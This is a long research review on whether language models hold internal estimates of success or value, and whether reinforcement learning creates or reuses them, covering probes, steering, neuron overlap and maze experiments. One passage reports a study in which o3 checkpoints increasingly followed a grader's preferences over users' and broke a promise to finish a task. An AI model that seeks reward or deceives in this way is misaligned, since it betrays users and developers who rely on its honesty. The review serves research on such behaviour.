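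A further test is whether the model uses an altered estimate correctly. Shih and colleagues ran such a test on models they had trained to track a changing state and write it down after each move. They altered the hidden state behind one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the next state the model wrote followed from the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after control edits. When they changed the next move, the model's output changed to match.

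A test of the value axis could vary the penalty for mistakes. A model that estimates its chance of success at 0.6 should answer if mistakes carry no penalty and decline if the penalty is large. If the axis carries this estimate, the same edit to it should have different effects depending on the penalty stated in the instructions. A direction that only made the model keep going would reduce checking whatever the stated penalty.

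### Confidence and the decision not to answer

The best evidence that models act on their own confidence comes from tests with short factual questions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four answers and then with a fifth option, to abstain. They measured confidence in the first round, mainly from the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, and used it to predict when the model would abstain in the second.

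GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which ones, with an effect roughly ten times as large as that of question difficulty. In another round, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. GPT-4o's choices then depended on both its earlier confidence and the threshold. This is consistent with the model using its confidence to decide, although measuring confidence beforehand can't rule out a common cause of both.

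They also steered Gemma 3 27B, using pushes of at most 6% of the hidden state's typical length. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. Such large effects from fairly small pushes are more persuasive than effects that need a push of 25%.

However, Kumaran and colleagues built the direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which the preference was weak. The direction may therefore contain a plain inclination to abstain. They calculate that shifts in confidence account for 67% of the steering effect, but their measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstention option. Gemma always picked the most probable option, so that measure is very close to the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

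Three of the four models could output only a few tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about when a model will go back over a line in a long solution. The experiment also shows that a model can act on a poor estimate. In Gemma, a probe on the hidden state just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUC of only 0.59, and the probe's information about correctness didn't help predict abstention beyond what the two measures of confidence already provided.

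### Preference training raises the value of arbitrary words

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether training could change readings on the value axis without mentioning value. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list of four or five.

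The researchers placed each word from a list in the assistant's reply and took the reading at that word. The preferred word had the highest reading in 36.2% of trials, up from 21% before training, and its share rose in 44 of the 50 models. In ordinary sentences, readings on preferred words rose about 25 times as much as readings on other words. When asked to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it.

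Jiang and colleagues conclude that the training made the models more confident after they did what it had rewarded. But DPO also makes the preferred word more probable in the model's replies, so the readings would also rise if the axis tracked how expected the text was. In another of their experiments, fine-tuning on worked solutions from GSM8K raised the readings on new GSM8K solutions but not on MATH-500, which could also reflect either confidence or familiarity. Comparing preferred words with words that ordinary fine-tuning had made equally probable would help separate the two explanations.

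The results are also evidence against the idea that the axis drives the choice of word. After training, the models picked their preferred word 88% of the time, so in at least half of the trials a model picked its preferred word even though another word on the list had a higher reading on the axis.

### Qwen3-8B did not learn by reinforcement

The value axis in Qwen3-8B may not be a product of reinforcement learning, even though Alibaba trained the Qwen3 family partly with GRPO. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), only the largest models went through the full training process, which included GRPO on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Qwen3-8B was distilled from those models in two stages, neither of which rewarded it for correct answers. It first trained on responses the larger models had written. It then wrote its own responses and learned to match the token probabilities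 that Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B gave for them.

The larger models may have passed on habits they acquired through reinforcement learning, including when to backtrack, and Qwen3-8B may have developed an estimate of success because this helped it copy them. The estimate could also have come from Qwen3-8B's original training on text. Jiang and colleagues say they did not study which stage of training produced the axis.

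They did find that later training changed the readings. On 57,432 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, Qwen3-8B had high readings for requests to extract information from a passage and low ones for politically sensitive questions. The base model, measured on the same axis, showed almost none of this pattern. But the axis came from the trained model's hidden states and may simply fit the base model less well. They also built an axis in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, where the AUC on new rules was about 0.8, so the method isn't limited to one network. The main tests of mathematics, code and steering all used Qwen3-8B.

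### Estimating success and seeking reward

A model could estimate whether its current attempt will succeed without seeking reward, that is, without choosing actions because they are likely to score well with a grader. For example, it might detect that a proof is failing and recheck it only because rechecking tended to precede correct answers in training, with no representation of a grader. A model could also seek reward without estimating success. It might write short answers because it has learned that graders score them higher, without tracking whether its reasoning is sound.

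In Qwen3-8B, a different direction affected choice. Jiang and colleagues built this "boundary axis" by comparing the first paragraph written after the player received a +1 for the correct rule with the paragraph that earned it. When they pushed a word in the user's list along this axis, the model picked the word 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. Pushing along the value axis had produced no increase. They suggest that the boundary axis reflects how likely something is to win the user's approval. The effect on choice was small, but it is a reason not to treat every reward-related direction as the same signal.

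The strongest evidence for reward-seeking is behavioural. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that graders preferred a certain coding style and that users or developers preferred the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows, and the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's as training progressed. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also describes a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time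 when the documents said that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% when they said that graders reward honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning seems to have made this model more responsive to what it believed a grader wanted, at least on the tasks tested. The experiments changed the model's beliefs about what earns reward, not its estimate of how well an attempt was going, so they don't show whether o3 has such an estimate or acts on it.

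## Whether reinforcement learning creates the signal or inherits it

Checking the base model for an internal signal can help show whether reinforcement learning created it. Xu and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B with two models trained from it by reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo and Qwen2.5-7B-PPO-Zero. Many of the same coordinates were value neurons in all three models. This suggests that the signal is inherited, although the comparison covers only the neurons' positions, not how well those neurons predict success.

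### Value neurons before and after training

Xu and colleagues trained a separate value probe on MATH500 for each model. They then compared the coordinates that survived pruning across models in each of layers 2 to 4, using the same overlap measure they had used to compare datasets (shared coordinates divided by the total).

| Coordinates kept | Base and SimpleRL-Zoo | Base and PPO-Zero | SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero | Chance |
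|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.723 | 0.705 | 0.676 | 0.333 |
| 10% | 0.429 | 0.408 | 0.362 | 0.053 |
| 1% | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.236 | 0.005 |

Two sets of $k$ coordinates with a Jaccard overlap of $J$ share $2kJ/(1+J)$ coordinates. The top 1% is about 36 coordinates, so the base model shares about 16 of its 36 value neurons with each trained model, and the two trained models share about 14 with each other. Two randomly chosen sets of 36 would share less than one on average.

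If reinforcement learning had built the signal from nothing, a probe on the base model would have been unlikely to pick these coordinates. Each trained model is also closer to the base model than to the other trained model at every level of pruning, as expected if both inherited the base model's arrangement and then drifted apart. But the difference is only about two coordinates in 36, and the comparison has no margin of error.

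The two trained models share twice as many value neurons as they would if the drift were random. If each training run had kept a random 16 of the base model's 36, they would share only about $36 \times (16/36)^2 \approx 7$. Perhaps all three probes select the same stable core of coordinates and select the rest partly by chance.

Testing this would require two probes on the same model, trained on different responses. If two such probes on the base model shared only 16 of 36 coordinates, the comparison would provide no evidence that reinforcement learning had moved the value neurons. If they shared 34, reinforcement learning would have moved about half of them.

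### What shared positions leave open

The comparison doesn't include the accuracy of the base model's probe, so it can't show whether training improved the signal. The same neurons could predict success poorly in the base model and well in the trained one. The comparison also doesn't show whether training made the model rely on the signal more. Zeroing the neurons in both models would be a first test of that, though in either model, performance could drop because of general damage rather than the loss of the signal.

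The overlap also fits the sceptical view. If the probes detect how hard a question is, and the base model already represents difficulty, the trained models will have inherited that representation in the same coordinates.

The overlap may also be unrelated to success, since inherited differences in the scale of activations could lead any probe to similar coordinates in all three models. But Xu and colleagues found that in the 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model, the coordinates from a next-token probe overlapped with the value neurons by only 0.7%, compared with 0.5% by chance. Different probes on one model therefore don't all identify the same coordinates.

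The missing control is to compare the base and trained models using a probe for something unrelated to reward. If next-token neurons also had an overlap of about 0.28 between the two models, the result for value neurons would show only that training leaves most features in the same neurons. A stricter control would keep the loss that ties each estimate to the next and change only the target, such as to whether the final answer is an even number. Coordinates that the loss selects because they are steady would then appear in both comparisons.

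### Sharpening and expansion

Whether the signal is new is part of a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Researchers often test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

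Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises this to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but average pass@32 falls from 97% to 50%. The model is now right more often on the first attempt but solves fewer problems over many attempts, which is called sharpening.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens what a model can already do, because it stopped improving pass@k once $k$ was large enough. Later work suggests that this result depends on how the model was trained beforehand. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to checkpoints along the way. On GSM8K, GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a checkpoint. When they first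 fine-tuned the checkpoint on worked solutions, GRPO still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, which left less to discover.

SimpleRL-Zoo also applies GRPO directly to base models, so the first result is more relevant. But a rise in pass@32 doesn't prove that the base model lacked the solutions. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@32 on that problem is only 28%. If training raises the success rate to 10%, pass@32 rises to 97%, even though the base model could already solve the problem occasionally.

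*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that the base Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but that the trained model got right. With 64 sampled answers per problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate on a single sample was 23.5%.

The text that the base model learned from also limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Bansal and colleagues found smaller benefits on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the original training increased the gain from GRPO far more than quadrupling the model's size did.

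Even if training only sharpens a model, making it more likely to produce solutions the base model could already write, it changes what an accurate estimate of value should be. If training raises the model's success rate on a problem from 10% to 90%, an estimate inherited unchanged from the base model will be badly wrong. A trained model whose internal estimate matches its new success rates must have updated that estimate. Evidence for sharpening is therefore weaker evidence for an unchanged value signal than it first appears.

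### Choosing among known strategies

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled what a model knew before reinforcement learning. They used arithmetic on 11 elements with scrambled names so that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could not rely on familiar sums. In some problems the model had to find the result from a starting element and a list of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting element.

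The researchers fine-tuned the model on problems with two to five steps, using solutions that worked forwards from the start, backwards from the end, or in a random mixture of the two. They then trained it with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps.

| Strategies in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy on the harder problems after GRPO |
|---|---|
| Forward only | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 50% |
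| Both | at least 95% |

All three versions started with about 80% accuracy on the easier problems. The model that knew both strategies at first chose between them at random, and GRPO taught it to match the strategy to the type of problem. The other two models made almost no progress on the type of problem that didn't suit their single strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge, but the model carried out the strategies it knew more reliably, especially when GRPO used problems harder than those in the fine-tuning data.

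They suggest that the increase in backtracking reported for DeepSeek-R1 may have a similar cause, with the model learning during training when an existing habit helps. In one test, they used a set of problems in which 90% suited forward reasoning, and the share of forward solutions rose to match. A behaviour can thus become much more common because the model has learned which problems it suits.

This experiment shows how a policy might improve without estimating its chance of success. The wording of each problem reveals its type, so a rule linking problem types to strategies is enough. Backtracking is harder to explain this way, because the need for it depends on what has gone wrong in the current solution. To choose well when to backtrack, the model would need some sign of an error, though not necessarily an estimate of success.

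### Small changes inside the network

If reinforcement learning built a new value signal, one might expect large changes to the hidden states. Du and colleagues looked for such changes in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 13 checkpoints over 600 steps of GRPO. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on hidden states from all 13 checkpoints, so each feature had the same direction throughout. Separate autoencoders would have numbered their features differently, making them hard to match across checkpoints.

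The changes were gradual and concentrated in about ten features. The largest change in any feature's average activity was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the layer studied most closely. The features that became more active mainly responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting. About 86% of the total increase came in the first 50 steps.

Du and colleagues then added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's hidden states. The "strict" measure counts only correct answers inside the markers that training rewarded, while the "lenient" measure counts correct answers with or without the markers.

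| Model | Strict accuracy (%) | Lenient accuracy (%) | Answers inside markers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Before GRPO, with steering | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After GRPO | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Steering reproduced the gain in strict accuracy, most of which came from presenting answers in the required form. The differences in lenient accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. This result partly reflects the reward, which required the markers. SimpleRL-Zoo had no separate format reward, so its training encouraged this formatting less. Training for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate improved more than the format, raising lenient accuracy from about 30% to 41%.

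Du and colleagues identified a group of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them reduced its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. These features faded as the original model wrote a solution but stayed active in the trained model. The study did not search for value, but an inherited estimate of success could likewise exist in both models and last longer after training. Comparing the models only at the end of the question would not reveal this difference.

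The weights themselves change in a fairly simple way, according to Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They subtracted each of a base model's weight matrices from the corresponding matrix in the trained model and split the difference $\Delta W$ into separate components. The largest component has the form

$$\Delta W^{(1)} = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top, \qquad \Delta W^{(1)} x = \sigma_1 (v_1^\top x)\, u_1$$

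When a matrix receives an input $x$, this component measures how far $x$ points along the direction $v_1$ and adds a proportional amount of $u_1$ to the output. Cai and colleagues added only this component for each matrix to the base model, scaled up to the size of the full change. On average, the result was 99.17% as accurate as the fully trained model. This ratio overstates the share of the improvement recovered. For example, if training raised accuracy from 40% to 55%, the unchanged base model would already be 73% as accurate as the trained one. In that example, though, a ratio of 99.17% would mean 54.5% accuracy, which is still nearly all of the improvement.

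Such an update is well suited to connecting things the network already represents. For example, if $v_1$ detected an existing sign of trouble and $u_1$ made the word "Wait" more likely, training could make the model backtrack in response to an estimate it previously didn't use. This example is hypothetical, since the accuracy results don't show what the directions mean. Many such updates across the layers could also combine to compute something new.

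Cai and colleagues found that distillation and fine-tuning on examples changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much as reinforcement learning did. Because reinforcement learning changes the weights so little, most coordinates in a SimpleRL-Zoo model probably keep the roles they had in the base model. This makes the control probe more important, because overlap between the models may be normal for any quantity they represent.

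### Board values during tic-tac-toe training

Of these studies, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Nagar and Tan used GRPO to train three small instruction-tuned models to play tic-tac-toe, saving a checkpoint every 300 steps. They gave every checkpoint the same boards and trained new probes on each one to predict facts about the board from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

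One of these facts, the strategic situation, is close to value. Nagar and Tan worked out every position to the end of the game and labelled it by its situation, such as a guaranteed win, a draw, or a threat that the player must block. The original models chose a best move 0.4% to 8.0% of the time, even when the researchers forced them to use the required answer format, while the trained models did so 27% to 76% of the time.

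The probes for strategic situation performed about as well after training as before. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, their AUC was 0.686 before training and 0.684 at the end. A more flexible probe scored 0.75 before and 0.73 after. The AUC also hardly changed in the other two models, a smaller Qwen model and a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

Training did change which facts were most prominent. Nagar and Tan reduced the hidden states to a two-dimensional map and measured how cleanly its main axis separated the boards. In layer 12 of the larger Qwen model, separation by whose turn it was fell to about a seventeenth of its original level, while separation by how far the game had progressed rose 8.5-fold. Yet probes could already decode both facts perfectly before training. A reader who sees only a map or a list of the most active features could therefore conclude that training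 created a representation when it only made an existing one more prominent.

These results are evidence against the idea that a value estimate must become clearer as a policy improves, but they don't settle the question for mathematical reasoning. The strategic labels give the value of a board under perfect play, which can differ greatly from the chance that a small, error-prone model will win. The probes also read the hidden state before the model had written any reasoning, so they could not detect an estimate that develops during a solution. Nagar and Tan also labeled the boards by whether the model's own move was correct, which is closer to value as defined here, and found no clear separation on the map. But the map is a weak test, because it also didn't show the strategic information that the probes partly recovered.

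### An experiment on successive checkpoints

A more decisive experiment would apply the same method to unfinished mathematical solutions. Researchers would collect several partial solutions to each problem and have every checkpoint of a training run read the same text. Each checkpoint would also finish each partial solution many times, giving a direct estimate of its value for that checkpoint. They would then train probes of the same design at each checkpoint and test how well the probes ranked partial solutions to the same problem.

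Comparisons of a model before and after training need to use the same text because reinforcement learning changes what the model writes, for instance by making it check its results more often. A solution that substitutes its answer back into the equation contains good evidence of whether the answer is right, so a probe could become more accurate even if the model had become no better at judging its work. *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* illustrates the wider problem of unmatched inputs. Its method found no features specific to either set of activations in any of 12 trials when the two sets were identical, but found many when the sets came from two halves of the base model's data.

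A second run would use the same problems and settings but assign rewards at random. Its advantages $\hat A_i$ would be unrelated to the responses $o_i$, so the average update, before clipping, would be

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A_i \nabla \log \pi(o_i)] = \mathbb{E}[\hat A_i]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(o_i)] = 0$$

A change that appeared in both runs would not depend on rewarding correct answers. The researchers could also apply the base model's probe to later checkpoints without retraining it. The three views make different predictions about how well the probes would distinguish partial solutions to the same problem.

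| Measurement | If a capable policy comes to carry value | If text prediction supplies the estimate | If a policy needs no estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New probe on the base model | Poor | Already good | No better than a classifier that reads the words |
| New probes during normal training | Improve with the policy | Change little | Still no better than the classifier |
| New probes during training on random rewards | Stay poor | Change little | Still no better than the classifier |
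| Base model's probe on later checkpoints | Misses the new signal | Keeps working | Still no better than the classifier |

A mixed result is quite possible. If probes were accurate before training and improved only with real rewards, that would suggest the model inherited an estimate and then refined it. Applying the base model's probe to a later checkpoint would be especially useful on partial solutions whose chance of success had changed during training. If the probe's readings matched the later checkpoint's success rates better than the base model's success rates, training must have updated the estimate in the same place the base model represented it.

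AUC would be misleading here because sharpening can raise it without improving the estimate. If training moves half the partial solutions from a value of 0.8 to 0.95 and the other half from 0.2 to 0.05, the AUC of a perfect probe rises from 0.80 to 0.95. Comparing the probe's readings with the sampled values would avoid this problem.

The random-reward run might also fail as a control. Du and colleagues cite a study by Shao and colleagues in which even spurious rewards improved accuracy by drawing out habits learned in the original training. If random rewards also improved accuracy here, a stronger signal in both runs could still result from better reasoning. Researchers would therefore need to report accuracy alongside the probe results and repeat the experiment outside the Qwen2.5 family, whose base models already check their work unusually often.

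## Whether the signal stands for reward: the maze experiments

Researchers have made this kind of before-and-after comparison in a maze, where every outcome is worth a known number of points. The maze also helps to show what a success-related signal stands for, which experiments with math problems leave open. A direction in the hidden state that separates good outcomes from bad ones may represent the reward, what the model expected, or just the sentence describing what was coming.

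### A maze of neutral emoji

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained several language models by reinforcement learning to move through a maze made of emoji. Stepping on one emoji earned a reward, stepping on another earned a punishment, and a third marked the ordinary path. They chose emoji with no obvious emotional meaning, such as a ruler and a card index, so that the models would have no initial reason to treat one as good and another as bad. They found the same effects when they swapped the emoji's roles.

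They then took hidden states from episodes that ended on each kind of tile. If $g$, $m$ and $p$ are the averages for the rewarded, punished and path tiles, the reward and punishment vectors are

$$v_{\text{gold}} = g - \frac{m+p}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{mold}} = m - \frac{g+p}{2}$$

After training, the two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine as low as −0.947 at one layer. The formula itself produces some of this opposition. If the three averages were equally far apart, forming an equilateral triangle, the cosine would be −0.5 even if the model had no scale from bad to good. A cosine near −0.95 requires a much flatter triangle, with a height about a quarter of its base if the other two sides are equal. The average for the path tile then lies roughly midway between those for the punished and rewarded tiles, as expected on a scale from bad to good.

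David Africa's replication, in *functional-wellbeing*, used rewards of +20 and −10, with −0.1 for each ordinary step. The cosine, averaged over the later layers, was −0.86 in Qwen3-14B, −0.54 in Qwen3-4B, and +0.09 in a Llama-3.1-8B model that never mastered the maze. Qwen3-14B had a cosine of +0.15 early in its training, so the opposition developed as the model learned. The cosine for Qwen3-4B is only slightly lower than it would be if the three tiles were all equally different from one another.

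### Effects outside the maze

More surprisingly, the vectors also affected models that had never been in the maze. Adding the punishment vector to these models' hidden states made them describe themselves negatively, express uncertainty, refuse requests, and backtrack to a degree that Han and colleagues call pathological. The punishment vector also made words about failure and impossibility more likely, and it aligned with vectors for negative emotions. The reward vector showed the opposite pattern. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, readings along the reward vector were higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, even among answers given with similar confidence.

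Han and colleagues call this a "functional welfare axis", meaning the model's estimate of its success or failure in pursuing its goals. They argue that reinforcement learning used an existing axis rather than creating one, because the vectors affected models before any maze training and similar effects appeared in models trained only to predict text. The conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, also describes the representation as already existing in the base model.

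The steering results support part of this claim. They show that later layers of an untrained model respond consistently to the direction, but they don't show that the model normally uses it. The correlation with correct answers doesn't have this problem, but the difficulty of the questions might explain that correlation.

The effects largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on examples, which involves no score. Learning what to do in the maze may therefore be enough to produce the axis, even without reward. After either kind of training, the model would rarely step on a punished tile, so the axis may partly represent a departure from its usual behaviour. That would also fit the uncertainty and the backtracking.

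### One outcome, two histories

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what such a direction represents. The model makes 15 moves in a maze on an 11-by-11 grid. The prompt says that moving onto one kind of tile adds 15 points and moving onto another kind subtracts 15. At a fixed point in each episode, a wind carries the agent onto one of these tiles, whatever it does. In some episodes, the prompt announces the wind three steps ahead and names the tile. In matched episodes, the wind comes without warning.

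In the main test, the environment then reports the change in score, either as a number (+15 or −15) or as a sentence. In a separate check, every model could tell from either form whether its score had gone up or down. After the report, the model has been told the same outcome in both histories.

If a direction measured only that outcome, its reading should be the same with or without a warning. A prediction error should depend strongly on the warning, because an unannounced wind produces an error of plus or minus 15 points, while an announced one is already included in the expected total and produces no error when it arrives. A lasting trace of the announcement would show the opposite pattern, differing between good and bad winds only when they had been announced. The table shows the gap between good and bad winds that each account predicts, in points and without discounting.

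| If the direction measured | Gap after an announced wind | Gap after an unannounced wind |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | 30 | 30 |
| The prediction error at the wind | 0 | 30 |
| What the announcement led the model to expect | 30 | 0 |

By this stage, value in the strict sense should no longer include the wind's points, because the agent has already received them. Value could still differ between good and bad winds if where the agent lands affects what it can earn next, but this difference would be the same with or without a warning.

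Li and colleagues built the direction by subtracting the average hidden state after bad winds from the average after good ones. They fitted it on 100 maze layouts and tested it on 200 others. To measure how well a direction from one condition works in another, they used the share of its discrimination above chance that survives:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{transferred}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{same condition}} - 0.5}$$

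The table gives the results for two directions. The first was fitted on numeric reports and applied to verbal ones, both without a warning. The second was fitted on announced winds and applied to unannounced ones, both with numeric reports.

| Model | Numeric AUC | Read on verbal | Retained | Announced AUC | Read on unannounced | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.670 | 0.648 | 0.87 | 0.830 | 0.580 | 0.24 |
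| Qwen3-8B | 0.692 | 0.667 | 0.87 | 0.827 | 0.598 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.579 | 0.626 | 1.61 | 0.751 | 0.584 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.942 | 0.930 | 0.97 | 0.886 | 0.711 | 0.55 |

The direction depends little on whether the score appears as a number or in words, but a good deal on whether the model was warned. The signal seems to combine the outcome with what the model had been led to expect. A warning should make no difference if the signal reflects only the outcome. The signal doesn't fit a pure prediction error either, because the gap after announced winds should then be close to zero, and it is large in every model.

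The contrast between the two kinds of transfer is somewhat weaker than the "retained" columns suggest. In Qwen3-4B, even a direction fitted on unannounced winds reaches an AUC of only 0.670 on them, so the transferred AUC could not have returned to 0.830 even if the two histories matched perfectly. Measured against 0.670, the direction fitted on announced winds recovers about 47% of the available discrimination instead of 24%. The same calculation, which is not in the paper, gives about half for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B and all of it for Gemma, whose signal is weak to begin with. Reverse transfer, from verbal to numeric reports, was also less reliable, ranging from 0.37 in Gemma to 0.88 in Qwen3-8B. With verbal reports in both histories, Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B retained about 0.7 of their discrimination from announced to unannounced winds, so dependence on history is clearest in the two Qwen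 models.

### Editing the announcement

Li and colleagues also edited the transcripts. In episodes with a warning, they replaced the announcement of a good tile with that of a bad one, or vice versa, and left everything else unchanged. One turn after the wind, this edit slightly reversed the average gap between good and bad outcomes in Qwen3-4B. In one pair of episodes, the gap went from 16.5 to −5.1. Swapping the sentence that reported where the agent had landed reduced the average gap by only 18%.

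The two edits are not equivalent, so this result is weaker evidence for a trace of the announcement than it looks. These transcripts didn't report the score, and the landing sentence gave only coordinates, which left the announcement as the only sentence that named the tile. Changing it therefore also changed what the model had reason to believe about the outcome, and a readout of the believed outcome would flip too. The tests with explicit score reports are better evidence because the model doesn't need the announcement there to know what happened.

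If the direction represents discounted value, the gap between good and bad should appear when the wind is announced and widen as the wind approaches. The gap widened by 0.12 to 0.41 standard deviations in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, but narrowed by 0.67 in Gemma. The direction may therefore behave somewhat like value in some models, but this is not a general property of good-bad directions.

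### Steering compared with removal

Before maze training, steering and removal experiments led to different conclusions about whether Qwen3-4B uses the direction. Li and colleagues first measured how far a bad announcement normally shifts the hidden state along the direction, then added a shift of that size in episodes without a warning. This changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while shifts of the same size in random directions changed at most 1%. A shift six times as large along the original direction changed about half of the moves. The natural-sized shift is more informative, and its effect was small compared with a real bad announcement, which changed about 41% of moves.

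They then removed the direction in episodes with a warning. Good and bad announcements led to different moves 31.3% of the time before the removal and 30.3% of the time after it. Removing the direction at three layers also made little difference. Almost all of the announcement's influence on the model's choices must therefore have come by some other route. Although the direction can steer this model, the model barely depends on it at the places tested. The value axis in Qwen3-8B has passed only the first of these two tests, steering.

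### Before and after maze training

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B in the maze using Han and colleagues' released settings, which use a variant of GRPO. In the trained model, the lowest cosine between the reward and punishment vectors was −0.948, almost exactly the original figure. They repeated every test on the same layouts.

One of these tests asks how well the direction predicts remaining return, the points still to be earned in the episode. They predicted the return from the agent's position, its progress, the turn number and a measure of surprise, with and without the reading along the direction. Its share is the part of the explained variance that disappears without it:

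$$\text{share} = \frac{R^2_{\text{with}} - R^2_{\text{without}}}{R^2_{\text{with}}}$$

| Measurement in Qwen3-4B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share in predicting return, no score reported | 0.033 | 0.376 |
| Share in predicting return, numeric reports | 0.037 | 0.301 |
| Reduction in the cue's effect on moves after removal at three layers | 2% | 19% |
| Retained from numeric to verbal reports | 0.87 | 0.97 |
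| Retained from announced to unannounced winds | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Part of the good-bad gap removed by swapping the announcement | 1.09 | 0.70 |

These are the most direct results so far on whether reinforcement learning strengthens a value-related signal. The direction became much more informative about future reward, and the model came to rely on it more. This increased reliance is especially relevant to the view that text prediction supplies an estimate and reinforcement learning connects it to behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, the direction could be used to steer the model, but the model itself hardly used it. Afterwards, removing the direction reduced the difference between the model's responses to good and bad announcements by about a fifth.

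Both changes look larger as ratios than in absolute terms. After training, all the inputs together explained only 26% of the variance in remaining return, so a share of 0.376 means the direction added about 10 percentage points. The cue also had about half as much effect on behaviour after training. The difference between the move probabilities after good and bad announcements fell from 0.239 to 0.113, on a scale from 0 (identical choices) to 1 (no overlap). Removing the direction reduced this difference by 0.004 before training and 0.022 after, so reliance on the direction increased about fivefold, but about four fifths of the cue's remaining effect did not depend on the direction at those sites.

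The signal still depended on history, but less than before. The directions fitted on announced and unannounced winds became more similar, and their cosine rose from 0.75 to 0.90 in the transcripts without score reports. The direction fitted on announced winds now recovered about 80% of the discrimination available to the one fitted on unannounced winds, up from 47%. The remaining difference was mostly in strength. The gap between good and bad was still much clearer when the model had received a warning, with an AUC of 0.89 compared with 0.69 without one.

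The main weakness is that the comparison rests on one training run. Li and colleagues also trained a second model with the settings in the original paper's appendix, which specifies a longer schedule than the released code and 8 problems per step instead of 64. That model learned less, with its average reward rising from about −40 to −20, while the main run reached −4. Its direction's share in predicting return was 8.8%, and the uncertainty interval included the 10% threshold that the researchers had set in advance for a substantial contribution. The effect may be weaker in this run because the signal grows with learning, but two runs are too few to establish this.

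The comparison also does not isolate the effect of reward. It has no run with random rewards and no supervised run, and Han and colleagues' results suggest that imitation might produce similar changes. The measure of return also comes from the rules of the maze, not from the model's own play. If training brought the model's play closer to what those rules reward, an estimate of the model's own prospects could have come to predict this measure better without becoming more accurate about the model itself. The trained model also visited different parts of the maze.

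### From the maze to a chain of thought

GRPO-style training can make a model depend more on a signal that was already present. This is the finding most likely to carry over beyond mazes, because the mechanism is not specific to them and is consistent with the overlap between value neurons in base and trained mathematics models.

The signal's content is much less likely to carry over. The maze prompt states what each tile is worth, and an announcement or a score report often states the outcome too. A model can therefore tell good winds from bad ones by remembering what it read, which a model working on an algebra problem can't do. The maze models in this test also chose each move without writing any reasoning, so they had no partial solution to evaluate. Qwen3-4B had already been trained to follow instructions, so its "before" condition isn't comparable to the base models in SimpleRL-Zoo.

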